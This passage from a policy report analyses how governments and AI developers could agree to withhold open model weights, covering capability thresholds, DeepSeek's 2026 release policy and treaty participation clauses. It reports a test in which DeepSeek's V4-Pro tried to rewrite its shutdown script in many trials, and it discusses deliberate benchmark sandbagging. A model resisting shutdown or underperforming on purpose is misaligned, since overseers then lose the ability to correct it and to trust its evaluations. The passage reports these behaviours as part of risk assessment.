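If the United States signed alone, the lag would not change, but its signature would have some value as a guarantee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would not publish their best models. China's signature alone would be enough for the example bargain, which needed a lag of more than five months. That one signature could replace those of eight companies, but China is also the government with the most to lose from a restraint. Replacing companies with governments therefore reduces the number of parties, but the holdout problem remains, with China as the main potential holdout.

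China also has little reason to go first. If its companies stopped publishing while American ones continued, customers who wanted downloadable models would turn to Amazon, Reflection AI and Nvidia. Beijing would probably insist that an American rule take effect at the same time, even though the American rule would not lengthen the lag until China joined. The EU would come next, because Mistral, though well behind Moonshot and Amazon, would then have the advantages of being the last publisher.

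Even a pact of all three would not cover developers in other countries. Cohere in Canada, LG in South Korea and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates have all published model weights. They are probably too far behind to undermine a pact now, but they too would gain customers as others stopped publishing. Some developers elsewhere build on Chinese weights. Singapore's national AI programme based a recent model on Qwen, and people have made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen models. These developers could go on modifying the weights they already have, but they would find it harder to keep up without new Chinese releases.

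A company might also move to escape the rules. Manus, which makes an AI agent, developed its technology in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced plans to buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus confirmed that the deal was off, as 荣 recounts. The new registration duty covers such transfers of control. The Chinese government evidently still has authority over a company whose founders and technology came from China, but none of the three governments would have authority over a team that trained its first model in Singapore.

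## Deciding which models the restraint covers

Companies and governments will find a restraint easier to accept if it exempts most models. Under a ban on publishing any weights, Alibaba would lose the many developers who build on its smaller Qwen models, even though hardly any of those models affect what a foreign government would pay for access to the frontier. A *capability-tiered restraint* applies only to models above some level of capability.

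Suppose the signatories agreed to publish a model only after the public had been able to use an equally good closed model for six months. The table applies that rule to the lags Raschka measured.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release | Extra wait under a six-month rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 71 | 112 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 130 | 53 days |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 | 88 days |
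| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 | 119 days |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | About 175 | About 8 days |

Moonshot would have published Kimi K3.1 Pro in early March 2027 instead of on 4 November 2026. Amazon would have lost about a week, and a developer further behind would have lost nothing. Most of the delay therefore falls on the few companies whose releases do the damage, and a negotiator can reserve any compensation for them. Those companies could sell hosted access while they waited, though this would help Moonshot less than most because it lacks the chips to serve its customers. Its model could also be overtaken during the four-month wait, since Muse Spark Open lost its lead among American open models in 47 days.

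### What to measure

Training compute, the number of operations a developer uses to train a model, has one great advantage as a yardstick. The developer can estimate it before training starts, so it can give notice months before there are any weights to publish. But compute measures what went into a model and not what the model can do. A common approximation for the number of operations is

6 × (parameters active for each token) × (tokens of training text).

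Many large models activate only a small part of their parameters for each token. Training a model with 2 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, on 40 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is about an eighth of the 10²⁶ limit in China's draft catalogue.

A developer near the limit could stop training just short of it, or leave some operations out of the total, such as those another model used to write training data. Outsiders could check the total only with records from the data centre. A compute limit also covers less over time. If better methods halve the operations needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ in two years and soon afterwards fall below the limit.

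Parameters are easier to verify because anyone can count them in the published file, but by then it is too late to stop the release. Özcan and colleagues call model size an imperfect proxy for capability and risk. They found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others. A parameter limit can separate models that differ this much in size, but it doesn't reliably show which of two very large models is better. A developer could avoid a limit of 2 trillion parameters by building a model with 1.9 trillion and training it for longer.

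Benchmarks measure what a model can do, which is closer to what a buyer of access cares about. But a limit based on rank is unstable. If a restraint covered the world's ten best models and a closed developer released three new versions, a model in eighth place could drop to eleventh, and its developer could then publish it unchanged. A limit based on scores avoids this, but the signatories would need to replace the tests as models approached full marks.

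Developers normally have an incentive to raise their benchmark scores by training on test questions, but a release limit based on those scores gives them an incentive to score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This can take as little as leaving out a recommended prompt, as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 showed. Commercial pressure discourages sandbagging, because a company that advertises a model as second best in the world will struggle to persuade inspectors that it is mediocre. A developer could also publish a model that scores just below the limit, then improve it a month later by releasing a small file of extra weights. The limit should therefore apply to the model together with anything its developer publishes to improve it.

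Tests of dangerous abilities suit a restraint meant to prevent misuse. They are less useful for an access bargain, because a model can be excellent at research, translation and ordinary programming while scoring poorly on every test of weapons knowledge. They also take time, as the rushed tests of Kimi K3 showed. A model that tests as safe may not stay safe for long, since anyone with the weights can retrain it. A serious test would therefore include trying to restore any dangerous abilities the developer had removed.

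### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek wrote the most detailed release limit of any Chinese developer. On 3 December it posted a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, which *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes at length. The company reaffirmed that it would keep publishing weights, but for the first time it specified when it would withhold them.

The policy covers four kinds of risk:

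- cyberattacks;
- chemical and biological weapons;
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving large numbers of people;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest models anyone can download and with the leading closed models. It does this separately for each risk and ignores the model's overall ranking, according to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026). Each comparison puts the model at one of three levels.

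| Level | Ability in one risk domain | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | Ordinary assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open model, below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, safeguards, a test without guardrails, committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a recorded safety margin, plus committee approval |

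The levels correspond closely to a release's effect on the open lag. An L1 release leaves the lag in that domain unchanged, because people can already download something better. An L2 release that beats the best open model shortens the lag, and an L3 release eliminates it.

The red lines come from a framework by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) explains that each of the five takes account of where people would use the model, who might threaten harm and how much the model would help them. For an L2 release, DeepSeek must also favour safeguards that keep working after publication and consider releasing the model in stages.

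The test without guardrails matters because the filters on DeepSeek's own servers do not come with the downloaded weights. Concordia AI had recently tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro at the company's request. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of trials without the filters and 12% with them. Testing only the hosted service would have made the downloadable model look much safer than it was.

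DeepSeek approves hosting and publication separately, so it could sell access to a model whose weights it withholds. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Publication at L2 or above needs the approval of an ethics committee. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts (刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

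Much depends on that committee's judgement. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy sets no fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish the full analysis of safety margins. DeepSeek keeps its evaluators organisationally separate from the teams that manage releases, which should help, but everyone involved works for a company that gains from publishing. 刘 doubts that companies will enforce such rules strictly when safety conflicts with profit. The policy does require each model to come with a public statement of the risks assessed and the reasons for release, so outsiders could at least compare those reasons with their own test results.

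The policy's status is also uncertain. On 4 December, 观察者网 found that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy, or it may only be revising the text. A negotiator should not yet treat the policy as a firm commitment.

Even in full force, the policy would only partly protect an access bargain. Moonshot says it cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before release, and 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. If DeepSeek did the same with a model that was also weak in the other three domains, the model would be at L1 in all four, and DeepSeek could publish it immediately even if it was second best in the world at everything else. Closed models could then remain valuable for cyber defence but lose their advantage in most other work.

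### The Diffusion Rule and *Beyond the Binary*

The American export rule of January 2025, known as the Diffusion Rule, combined a fixed compute threshold with a comparison to open models. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explained. It exempted models with published weights, and also closed models less capable than the best open one, since foreign buyers who could not get such a model could download a better one.

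That second exemption would have let foreign developers narrow the American export control by publishing their models' weights. When Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale in October 2026, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index. If the rule had still been in force and officials had used that index, the Chinese company Moonshot would have immediately exempted every closed model then on the index, except Opus 5.5, from the licence requirement by publishing Kimi's weights.

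The reasoning behind the exemption is sound, because guarding a closed model's weights protects little once anyone can download an equally capable model. But the rule did nothing to prevent such open releases, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises it for leaving most open-source development outside export controls. An access bargain has to limit the open releases themselves.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered scheme that does not depend on what rivals have published. Developers would release weights only if they had credible evidence that they could reduce the risks effectively, and more dangerous models would require more evidence. Safety institutes and other outside experts would set the thresholds and assess models, while governments would enforce the rules. DeepSeek's policy, by contrast, leaves nearly all of these jobs to one company.

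The proposal responds to a gap found by Özcan and colleagues. Companies have no common standard for deciding when to publish, so one can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. Özcan and colleagues also report that Meta published its most advanced models of the time without any public assessment against its own safety framework. An absolute test of this kind would block the release of a dangerous model even if a more dangerous one were already available. It would do little for an access bargain, though, because a developer could publish the world's best model once it had shown the model was safe.

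### How a relative threshold drifts

DeepSeek's levels and the Diffusion Rule's second exemption both use a *relative threshold*, a release limit defined by comparison with other developers' models. Some company safety frameworks contain similar clauses about competitors. Under such a limit, a company doesn't have to withhold something its customers can download elsewhere, but every outsider's release raises the limit for everyone else.

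Suppose DeepSeek's policy had applied in early July 2026 and ExploitBench alone had determined a model's cyber level. The best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 24%, so a DeepSeek model that scored 28% would have been at L2 and needed the committee's approval. When Kimi K3 came out with a score of 32%, the same DeepSeek model would have dropped to L1. The company could then have published it after an ordinary assessment, although it was no less dangerous.

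Over several rounds, the result depends on whether signatories may only match the best open model or may slightly exceed it. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 and gains 10 points every four months, and the best open model scores 80. In each four-month round, one outsider builds on the best open model published before that round and publishes a model that scores 8 points higher. The signatories could train stronger models than the outsider, and only the agreement keeps them from publishing those models' weights.

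| | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | 110 | 120 | 130 | |
| Best open model if signatories have a fixed limit of 85 | 88 | 96 | 104 | 26 |
| Best open model if signatories may match the outsider | 88 | 96 | 104 | 26 |
| Best open model if signatories may exceed it by 4 | 92 | 104 | 116 | 14 |

If signatories may exceed the outsider by 4 points, the best open model improves by 12 points a round, faster than the closed ones. Each time the signatories pass the outsider, it builds on their weights, which allows them to go further still. In a year, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14, or 5.6 months of progress at the closed models' pace. One more round would reduce it to 4.8 months, less than the five months needed for the access bargain in the earlier example. Two signatories could also raise the limit without any outsider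 by taking turns to exceed each other.

If signatories may only match the outsider, their limit still rises by 8 points a round, but this does not reduce protection. The outsider has already put a model of that quality online, so the best open model is no better than it would be under the fixed limit. Matching also weakens the reward for staying out, because the outsider would again have to share the customers who want a downloadable model.

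A pure matching rule is hard to write, though. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 was 11 points wide, so a model that appears to match another may be several points better. Signatories could guard against this by keeping their releases a few points below the best open model, much as DeepSeek's L1 requires. They would also have to consider combinations of skills. If one open model leads in hacking and another in chemistry, a new model could score just below the leader in each and still be the first to offer both skills together.

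A signatory could get around a matching rule by giving its methods to a friendly start-up outside the agreement, waiting for the start-up to publish a model's weights, and then publishing the weights of a comparable model. To prevent this, the agreement would need to disregard releases by any company that a signatory owns, funds or supplies with technology.

Under its policy, DeepSeek records both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of a release to each risk, which could limit drift. A model slightly better than the best open one makes a small marginal contribution, but ten such releases in a row could add up to a large change. The policy does not appear to specify how large a cumulative contribution would stop a release, so this safeguard also depends on the committee.

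### Why a fixed limit grows stale

A fixed limit on capability does not drift, but it becomes harder to keep every year. In the example, after only three rounds, the outsider's model is 19 points better than anything the signatories may publish. Customers would move to the outsider, and the signatories would lose that business by withholding something already available.

Cheaper training also increases the number of developers outside the agreement who can exceed a fixed limit. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 halved roughly every nine months between 2019 and January 2026. At that rate, a model at the limit that cost $100 million to train would cost about $40 million after a year and $6 million after three. Many universities and start-ups could then afford to exceed a limit that only a few large companies could reach when they signed.

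As training methods improve, developers can build stronger models without exceeding a fixed compute limit, so the limit becomes too loose. A fixed capability limit instead becomes too strict over time, because it still covers models that have become ordinary.

### Combining a fixed limit with scheduled reviews

The signatories could fix the limit for a set period and then reset it by formula. Suppose they review it every year and set it 20 points below the best closed model. In the three-round example, the limit starts at 80. After a year the best closed model scores 130 and the outsider's scores 104, so the limit rises to 110. The gap, which had widened to 26 points, returns to 20 when the signatories publish up to the new limit. If closed models and the outsider keep improving at the same rates, the gap never falls below 20 points, or eight months.

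Just before an annual review, however, the signatories are 24 points behind the outsider, and some may decide to leave. With a review every four months, the limit would be 90, 100 and 110 after the three rounds, and the signatories would stay slightly ahead of an outsider that built on their weights. The gap would remain at 20 points. More frequent reviews therefore reduce the temporary protection somewhat but make the restraint tolerable for open-weight companies.

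Reviewing the limit cannot hold back an outside developer that improves quickly on its own. If that developer gained 12 points a round, it would reach 116 in a year and cut the gap to 14, even if the signatories published nothing. The negotiator would have to persuade it to join.

The formula should count only closed models. If it also counted open ones, an outsider could raise everyone's limit by publishing an open model shortly before a review. But excluding open models gives closed developers some power over their open-weight competitors, because a company that keeps its best model private also keeps the limit low. The signatories could reduce that power by also counting models that a closed developer has shown only to selected customers or government testers.

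The parties would also have to decide what happens if they disagree at a review. Companies that sell closed access gain by blocking any increase if the old limit stays in force, while companies that publish weights gain by blocking a renewal if it lapses. A formula that sets the limit automatically, unless a majority of each group votes to change it, would give neither group much reason to stall.

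The six-month rule from the start of this section works like a continuous review. It refers only to closed models, needs no vote, and lets a company predict roughly when it can publish. Its weakness is that if no better closed model appeared for six months, signatories could publish a model as good as the best closed one, and developers of closed models would have little left to offer except hosting and support.

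The same rule would let signatories publish the weights of a model with strong hacking skills six months after the public could first use an equally capable closed model, whether or not defenders were ready. A second, fixed limit could cover specific dangerous abilities, such as building complete cyberattacks unaided. Signatories would raise it only when a review found that defences had improved, regardless of how many closed models had already passed it.

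Compute could serve as an early warning in such a scheme. A developer would notify the others once a training run passed a set number of operations, and testers would then measure what the model could do. The threshold could be low, because a harmless model that crossed it would only undergo an unnecessary test.

The two limits would have held back different models in 2026. The general rule would have delayed the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights by about four months, but the model might have stayed within the cyber limit because Moonshot had cut its hacking skills. GLM-5.3 would probably have exceeded the cyber limit, since it could build complete attacks on its own. Z.ai could then have removed those skills, as Moonshot did, or withheld the weights until a review raised the limit.

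## Choosing a count, a share or both as the trigger

Under either limit, Z.ai would lose customers if it held a model back while Moonshot stayed free to publish a similar one. It could sign more safely if its promise took effect only after enough of its rivals had signed. Under a *minimum-participation clause*, an agreement binds nobody until a stated number, share or list of parties has joined. Its *entry into force* is the moment it becomes binding on those parties. Diallo notes in a study of these clauses that a treaty does not bind even the states that have ratified it until it meets its threshold. Almost all environmental treaties have such a clause.

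### How a threshold changes the decision to join

A developer that signs early risks little, because it can keep publishing weights until enough others have joined. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) presents minimum-participation clauses as an answer to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate. A developer that decides late may be *pivotal*, meaning the agreement fails without it, so it cannot refuse and still benefit from its rivals' restraint.

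In the earlier game of ten players, each contribution took 7 from the player who made it and gave every player 2, and only four players cooperated. Suppose that, under a new clause, nobody contributes unless all ten join. Each player gets 20 − 7 = 13 if it joins and 0 if it refuses, so all ten have a reason to join. If the clause requires only seven, each member gets 14 − 7 = 7 and each of the three outsiders gets 14.

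Those outsiders do better than the 8 they would get with no clause. A player that expects to stay out therefore has a reason to vote for a threshold of seven. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) model countries that choose the threshold themselves before deciding whether to join. They find that only some countries join, and that the threshold holds this group together. In an earlier version (2003), they conclude that all countries may agree on a minimum even when some do not intend to sign.

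Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2014), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, reach a similar result for countries that differ from one another. Requiring everyone to join would be efficient, but a country with bargaining power over the clause can secure a lower threshold and stay out. This fits the preferences of climate delegates surveyed in Kesternich's *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016). Delegates from countries in transition favoured emission thresholds low enough for a treaty to start without their signature. Those from small countries wanted a large minimum membership, while those from industrialised countries preferred a small group of the largest emitters. If a strong open-weight developer argues for an 80% threshold instead of full participation, negotiators should therefore suspect that it may want to stay out.

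The threat that cooperation will collapse if the threshold is missed also has to be believable. If players missed the threshold of seven and four of them then cooperated anyway, an outsider would get 8, more than the 7 it would have earned by joining. A player confident of being an outsider in the smaller group would therefore refuse to join the larger one. Developers that sign a pact with a high threshold must convince the others that no smaller pact will replace it.

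### When the parties' interests are secret

Negotiators rarely know how much each party would lose by joining. *Ratification quotas in international agreements* (Kohnz, 2006) models this case using pollution. Each country that pollutes causes a harm of 1 to every country, including itself, and gains a benefit that the others cannot observe.

Suppose ten countries each emit one unit of pollution unless a treaty stops them, and the treaty takes effect once six ratify. Each country gains 4 from polluting, and each unit of pollution harms every country by 1. If exactly five others ratify, a country that joins them stops six units and gives up 4, so it gains 2. If six or more others ratify, joining stops only one more unit, so it loses 3. It therefore ratifies only if it thinks the first case is at least one and a half times as likely as the second. If the treaty instead needs all ten, every ratification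 is necessary, and a country gains 6 by ratifying if everyone else does too.

Kohnz finds that a threshold of 100% is best if no country gains more from polluting than the whole group loses. If some countries do gain more, they will never ratify, so a treaty with a 100% threshold will never take effect. The best threshold is then the lowest one at which the others will still ratify. Reflection AI might be a similar holdout among AI developers, because it built its identity on open models. Requiring its signature could block a pact that would have worked without it.

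The timing of signatures also matters. Kohnz finds that when some countries will never join, ratifying one by one produces a lower expected gain than ratifying simultaneously, because early decisions reveal information that lets some willing countries stay out. In *Not It*, McEvoy finds that people in laboratory games rush to opt out when free-riding pays more. Developers could avoid both problems by signing on the same day.

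*Creating a good atmosphere* (Black, Levi and de Meza, 1993) simulated countries with a range of possible benefits. The best threshold, as a fraction of the countries, changed little with the number of countries, and having more countries could even improve a treaty's prospects. But according to Kohnz, the best fraction did depend on how the benefits were distributed. This makes the result hard to apply to AI, because what each developer gains by publishing is mostly guesswork. All these models also treat pollution as a sum, whereas withholding weights follows the weakest-link rule.

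### What people do in experiments

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, had 72 people play 20 rounds in groups of six that chose their own thresholds. In each round, the players voted on how many members a coalition would need, then decided one after another whether to join, while watching the others' choices. Each player started with 10 units. Members of a successful coalition gave up all 10, and in the simplest version of the game each member's contribution paid 4.5 units to everyone in the group.

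In half the sessions every contribution was useful, so the group earned the most if all six players joined. Groups adopted a threshold of six in 86 of 120 rounds, and the coalition formed in 82 of those. Across all thresholds, coalitions formed in 85% of rounds, and players earned 87.5% of the possible maximum. Three earlier experiments with similar incentives but no threshold had reached 60.5%, 57.9% and 22%. The 22% figure comes from *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010), where few players joined the coalitions that required the most of their members. The comparison is loose because the games also differed in other ways.

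In the other sessions, contributions beyond the third were worthless, so three members were enough. Coalitions formed in only 47.5% of rounds, even though this should have been easier. Groups that adopted a threshold of three met it 28 times out of 59. In the simplest version, each member of a three-person coalition ended with 13.5 units and each outsider with 23.5, compared with 10 for everyone if the coalition failed. Many players gave up a gain of 3.5 to stop someone else from gaining 13.5 without contributing. In 18 of the 31 failures, the person who blocked the coalition had voted for the threshold of three.

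In *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012) imposed thresholds on 196 students instead of letting them vote. Each student in a group of four had 20 units per round, and every unit contributed paid 0.4 to each group member. If the group met its threshold, those who had joined had to contribute all 20 units.

| Threshold | How often the group met it | Average contribution, out of 20 |
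|---|---|---|
| All four | 57% | 13.6 |
| At least three | 44% | 9.3 |
| All four, then three on a second attempt | 53% | 12.4 |

The differences in how often groups succeeded could be due to chance, but the lower contributions under the three-member rule are unlikely to be. Lowering the threshold did not make success more likely, because fewer people were willing to join. Students were also less willing to form a group of three after failing to form a group of four than when the target was three from the start. Developers who plan to fall back on a smaller pact may likewise find that the first refusal has made the others less willing to join.

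The two teams disagree somewhat about fairness. McEvoy and colleagues attribute the blocked coalitions to a dislike of unequal payoffs, while Gerber and colleagues point out that many of their groups tolerated a free-rider. Both teams favour a threshold that includes everyone whose contribution is useful. But every player in both experiments gained from full cooperation, so neither experiment included a player like Kohnz's heaviest polluter.

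A threshold also has to be clear. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group bought too few, each student lost €15. Some groups knew they needed 150 chips, while others knew only a range, from which a computer drew the exact number afterwards.

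When players knew exactly how many chips their group needed to avoid the loss, eight of ten groups avoided it. When they knew only that the number lay between 145 and 155, four groups bought enough to be completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping. When the range was 140 to 160, all ten groups failed. This collapse is predictable from the payoffs. If the range is R chips wide, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/R. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return, so it is worth buying only if 15/R is at least 0.95, meaning R is at most 15.8. The share of players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged also fell, from 98% when the number was certain to 18% when it lay between 100 and 200.

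The students faced a threshold set by nature, and they did not get their money back if they missed it. A treaty with a minimum-participation clause carries less risk, because parties owe nothing if too few join. But a party that cannot tell whether the treaty is one signature short or ten cannot tell whether its own signature would bring it into force, so it loses its best reason to sign. An AI pact should therefore use a number that everyone can check.

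### Six treaty clauses

The texts of six treaties contain the following triggers. In the first four, the parties must meet both conditions.

| Treaty | Number that must join | Share they must represent |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 (Article 16) | 11 | Two thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption of the controlled chemicals |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 (Article 25) | 55 | 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions |
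| Ballast Water Convention, 2004 (Article 18) | 30 | 35% of world merchant shipping by gross tonnage |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 (Article 21) | 55 | 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 (Article 15) | 50 | None |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 (Article 30) | 5, including 3 Council members | None |

The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, could take effect only after at least eleven countries with at least two thirds of consumption had joined. The share test worked well because a country's consumption is a fair measure of the harm it does, so those countries could deal with about two thirds of the problem. The count kept a few large consumers from starting the treaty by themselves. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its text allowed. It also restricted trade with countries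 outside it, which gave them a separate reason to join.

The Ballast Water Convention took much longer. Ships take on seawater to stay stable, and they spread species around the world when they discharge it. The count was easier to meet than the tonnage share. More than 50 states had joined by September 2016, when Finland's ratification lifted their share of world tonnage above 35%. Some months earlier, new ratifications had brought the total so close that officials had to recalculate the size of the world's fleets, and the total turned out to be just short. The Kyoto and Montreal clauses avoid such recalculations by using a fixed base year.

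Panama had the world's largest fleet by flag, but it was still outside the Ballast Water Convention when the convention met its conditions for taking effect. It joined a month later. Its absence was tolerable because members must also apply the convention's rules to ships from non-member states, so a Panamanian ship would have had to comply in any member's port. An AI pact would have no similar control over model weights, which people can copy anywhere.

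A trigger based only on a count suits treaties that aim to set a norm. The nuclear weapons ban took effect in January 2021 without any of the nine nuclear-armed states. Its supporters wanted to stigmatise the weapons and could start doing so without the states that had them. The Council of Europe convention commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used. Ratification by Andorra, Iceland, Moldova, Norway and San Marino, which all signed on the first day, would be enough to bring it into force. A count alone would be useless for a restraint on publishing weights, since fifty governments with no frontier developer could bring the restraint into force while every important company kept publishing.

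### How Russia became pivotal to Kyoto

If a treaty takes effect only when its members have a combined share of at least T, a party with share w can block it alone when 1 − w is less than T. Under Kyoto's 55% test, a country would have needed more than 45% of the industrialised countries' emissions to block the treaty alone. None had that much. The United States had the largest share, 36.1%, and Russia had 17.4%.

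In March 2001 the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which needed ratification by countries with at least 55% of the industrialised countries' 1990 emissions. The remaining industrialised countries had 63.9%, so the treaty could still enter into force, but without Russia they would have had only 46.5%. The US withdrawal therefore gave Russia a veto. The protocol met its count in May 2002, when Iceland became the 55th party, but did not meet its share until two and a half years later. By 2004 the industrialised countries that had ratified accounted for about 44% of emissions, and Australia, with about 2%, could not have made up the difference.

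Russia used its position to win concessions. At the Marrakesh talks in November 2001, it nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests, from about 17 to 33 million tonnes a year. In May 2004, the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. President Vladimir Putin said the EU's flexibility in the trade talks would make Russia more favorable to Kyoto, and promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it took effect on 16 February 2005.

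Russia gave up almost nothing by joining Kyoto. Its target was to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and emissions had fallen by roughly a third since the collapse of Soviet industry, so it even had spare allowances to sell. Russia was rewarded mainly for being pivotal. China or Moonshot could demand far more, because each would be pivotal and would also lose something real by joining.

The Paris Agreement made such a veto much less likely by counting all countries' emissions. China had about 20% of the total and the United States about 18%, so the rest of the world could have met the 55% test without either of them. Both joined in September 2016, and the agreement took effect that November, less than eleven months after its adoption. Countries could accept the low threshold because each set its own target and gave up little if others stayed out.

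### What a share could measure in AI

The share of computing power used to train frontier models resembles the share of emissions, and it would be a poor trigger. If frontier training is split the way the DeepSeek founder's estimate of computing power suggests, American companies do about 95% of the American and Chinese total. They could meet an 80% threshold without any Chinese signatures, and the open lag would then stay the same. Companies also keep their training figures private, so the parties might not know how close they were to the threshold.

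The share of open-model downloads at least concerns published weights, but it measures popularity. Alibaba would count heavily because its small Qwen models are downloaded so often. A very large model such as Kimi K3 might count for little, even though a hosting company can serve thousands of customers from one copy. A newcomer such as Amazon would count for nothing on the day it released its first model. A developer that wanted a veto could also easily inflate its download count with a script.

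The share of developers above a given capability level who join comes closest to measuring what matters. Even so, if five developers could each publish a model good enough to ruin an access bargain, an 80% test would require only four of them to join, and the fifth could still ruin it.

The seven developers A to G from the earlier example would publish at lags of 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 12 and 18 months. Suppose they account for 10%, 15%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 15% and 5% of training compute, and for 12%, 8%, 10%, 40%, 10%, 15% and 5% of downloads.

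| Who signs | Share of compute | Share of downloads | Share of developers | Open lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except A | 90% | 88% | 86% | 3 months |
| A, B and C | 35% | 30% | 43% | 6 months |

The first pact reaches 80% on all three measures but achieves nothing, because A is still publishing its weights. The second falls short of 80% on every measure, yet it would produce a long enough lag for the access bargain in the earlier example.

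A share test can guarantee that a small but dangerous developer joins only if the threshold is high enough to give every larger developer a veto too. To make sure that A joins, a test based on compute would have to require more than 90%, which would give a veto to every developer with at least 10% of compute, meaning all of them except G. D, E and F could then demand concessions in return for signatures that the bargain does not need, as Russia did.

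A better condition would require every developer above a stated capability level to join, in effect a 100% share of a small group. The parties would have to fix the date on which they count that group, which would reduce the condition to a list of named developers. Without a fixed date, newcomers could delay the pact, so one ready to take effect in late November 2026 might have stalled on 1 December, when Amazon released Ergo.

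The parties could also make the desired result the trigger, so that the pact takes effect once the best open model from any outsider is at least five months behind the closed ones. This condition fits the pact's purpose, but measurements of the gap are too uncertain. Testers put GLM-5.2 anywhere from 3.4 to nearly seven months behind, so signatories could disagree about whether the pact was in force. The parties would have to name one index and one tester in the text and accept that tester's result.

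### Where a count still helps

A count is more useful for the governments that would accept limits on AI in return for access than for the developers that would supply that access. Developers give up revenue as soon as they stop publishing weights, and they get little for it if hardly any government accepts the limits. The clause could therefore have two parts, as the Kyoto Protocol's did. The restraint would take effect only when every developer able to ruin it had joined and, say, twenty governments had accepted the limits. No single government would matter much, so none could demand large concessions for being the twentieth.

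A second condition makes delay more likely, however, and delay is a bigger problem in AI than it was in shipping or climate policy. Kyoto took just over seven years from adoption to entry into force, and the Ballast Water Convention took more than thirteen. The Paris Agreement took eleven months, but even that would be a long time for a restraint on weights, since Moonshot published Kimi K3 and its successor 100 days apart. In the meantime, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges states that have signed a treaty not to defeat its purpose before it takes effect. That duty doesn't cover companies, so a company that had signed a private pact could keep publishing weights until the pact took effect, and might even hurry to release its best model before then.

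The clause should therefore include a deadline, such as six months, after which the signatures lapse unless the parties have met the threshold. A developer could then sign without committing itself indefinitely, and one whose signature was needed to meet the threshold could not hold out for years as Russia did. The deadline would also put pressure on the negotiator, who might accept bad terms in the final week. Signatories could reduce the damage from last-minute releases by promising to give two months' notice of any new weights, starting the day they sign rather than when the restraint takes effect.

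## Naming the parties that must join

If one developer can undo a restraint on publishing weights, the agreement can require that developer's signature before taking effect. A *named-party list* specifies the parties that must all join before an agreement binds anyone. It suits a weakest-link problem because nobody gives anything up until every essential party has joined. But each party on the list can block the agreement by doing nothing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, has such a list. It opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force.

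### How the test ban came to need 44 states

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states in its Annex 2 have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, these are the states that had nuclear power or research reactors and were members of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty.

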